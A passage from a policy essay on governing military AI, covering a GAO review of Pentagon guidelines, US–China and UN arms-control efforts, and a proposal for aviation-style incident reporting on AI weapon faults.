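The first figure is the least worrying, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. The other four teams may have had safer projects or may not have looked hard enough. The third figure is more worrying, because the whole case for correcting AI weapons through experience depends on somebody noticing their errors, and three officials could not say whether anyone would.

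Ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of three in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. Most of the officials said they had taken at least first steps towards following the guidelines.

The guidelines are also weaker than the directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who led the review. The office that teaches them had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill more. Rules can lapse this way without anyone repealing them. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to fix the staffing and to clarify the oversight office's duties, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

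### What rivals have promised each other

Agreements between rivals on military AI have so far been confidence-building measures, which are practices, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lower the risk of misreading an adversary. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these measures rely on openness and cooperation, whereas traditional arms control limits what each side may have.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes this as a sign that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The commitment was probably easy to make, since the United States had already declared the same policy in 2022 and few leaders want a machine to decide for them. The same article argues that governments take fewer risks with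 AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. If so, the promise would be hardest to keep for a government that expected to lose its missiles within minutes, because it would feel the most pressure to automate the decision. The statement provides no way to check whether a government has done so.

Chinese and American officials met again to discuss AI in May 2026. After Trump's summit with Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The channel could help an officer explain that a drone had strayed by mistake, much as Johnson explained what American aircraft were doing in 1967, but only if someone answers and the officer knows what the drone did.

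The United Nations has sought a stronger agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. An expert group was supposed to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement in 2026, but that year's talks appear to have produced no binding treaty. That July, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a ban on "killer robots", and Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observed that there was still no global control on such weapons. One obstacle is how to define an autonomous weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an influential proposal that would count a weapon as autonomous only if it expanded its own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude nearly everything armies use today.

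About sixty countries have also endorsed a non-binding, American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which sets out good practice. None of these newer texts is known to require a government to investigate an AI failure or tell anyone about it.

| Agreement | What it asks for | Must governments share incidents? | Must they investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between leaders | No | No |
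| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Safeguards and urgent warnings | Yes, if nuclear war could result | No |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Safe conduct near the other navy | Yes, through naval attachés | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Good practice in military AI | No | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | No | No |
| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Contact about AI incidents | Not in public accounts | Not in public accounts |

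### Borrowing from civil aviation

Airlines have gone much further. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation mistakes and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their mistakes, NASA's analysts remove the names, and anyone can read the results. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes punishment, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. International rules call for an investigation after an airliner crash to help prevent future accidents, but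 they do not cover military aircraft. The countries that built and operated the airliner can take part in the investigation.

A military version could start within one country. If software mistook a bus for a troop carrier, its operator would report the error to an office outside the chain of command. That office would remove the unit's name and warn everyone with the same software. The Pentagon still needs to improve how it shares lessons even internally. Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 GAO recommended that it find a way to share lessons from its project to link sensors and commanders across the services.

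Sharing fault reports with allies would help most when they use the same equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault appears once in 2,000 engagements and that five countries each have 400 engagements a year. A country would need to see the fault roughly twice to suspect a pattern. Each country alone has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it at least twice in a year. If they pool their reports, the chance rises to 26 percent.

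Rivals use different software, so they would learn less from each other's faults, but they might still want to know that an attack was a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with a forum where governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

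The most obvious objection is secrecy, since an enemy who learns from a report that a drone loses its target behind smoke can make smoke. An office could publish only the type of error, or hold back the details until engineers had fixed the fault, though some faults have no quick fix. Even close allies can disagree about what happened, as Britain and the United States did in their findings on the Tornado.

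It is also harder in war to promise that people who report their mistakes won't be punished. A pilot who admits to misreading an altimeter has usually hurt nobody, but an officer whose drone hit a bus may have killed everyone on it, and the families can reasonably expect more than an anonymous account of what went wrong. Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from legal ones. Armed forces could do the same, although India's dismissal of three officers over its stray missile in 2022 suggests this may be difficult.

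Rivals have difficulty checking each other's claims. When two warships collide, both crews see it and keep logs. But if one country's software misidentifies a target, the other country sees only the attack, and a government that had attacked on purpose could blame the software. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a 1987 treaty banned. They told the missiles apart with a detector that measured the neutrons each emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable tool exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet interpret a model's inner workings well enough to convince everyone.

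This objection applies strongly to a system that depends on trusting a rival's explanation, but much less to a modest agreement about conduct. Two navies could agree to keep their uncrewed ships away from each other's formations and have those ships signal that nobody is aboard. Each side could see whether the other complied.

### Does agreement need a fright first?

Kritski and Almeida argue that governments tend to act on dangerous technologies once they perceive an extreme risk, and that fear of military AI could therefore be useful. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people should let the worst possible outcome guide them before it happens. Their argument does not require a disaster to come first, though others conclude from the history of the hotline that one must.

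The hotline supports that view. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested such a link before the Cuban crisis, but the two governments set it up only afterwards, within a year. Similarly, governments adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on airliners in flight about nine months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The amendment entered into force only in 1998, ten years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655.

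Kritski and Almeida's example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, fits less well. No biological attack or near miss forced governments to adopt it. President Richard Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his officials thought the weapons had little military use. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. In 1995 governments also banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely.

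The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, so it was not a response to a sudden scare either. The first version was due to expire in November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) attributes the revision to new technology and to changes in the department and the security environment.

Governments can evidently agree without a crisis, at least when they are giving up something they do not much want. But many armed forces badly want autonomous weapons. A disaster might change that, but nobody has a full list of the crises that produced no rule, so it is easy to give too much weight to the ones that did.

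A crisis can also produce the wrong rule. After the attack on the USS Stark in 1987, the US Navy gave captains more freedom to fire first, which contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner the next year. The rule that follows a crisis depends largely on what people fear. Kritski and Almeida note that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage, and the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine says that rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An accident with a Chinese drone could therefore push the United States towards faster weapons as easily as towards an agreement.

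The fear a crisis causes also fades. Mowatt-Larssen thinks today's leaders have lost the fear their predecessors felt in 1962, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. The 1972 agreement was better able to last as fear faded, because it required the two navies to keep meeting whether or not anything had recently gone wrong.
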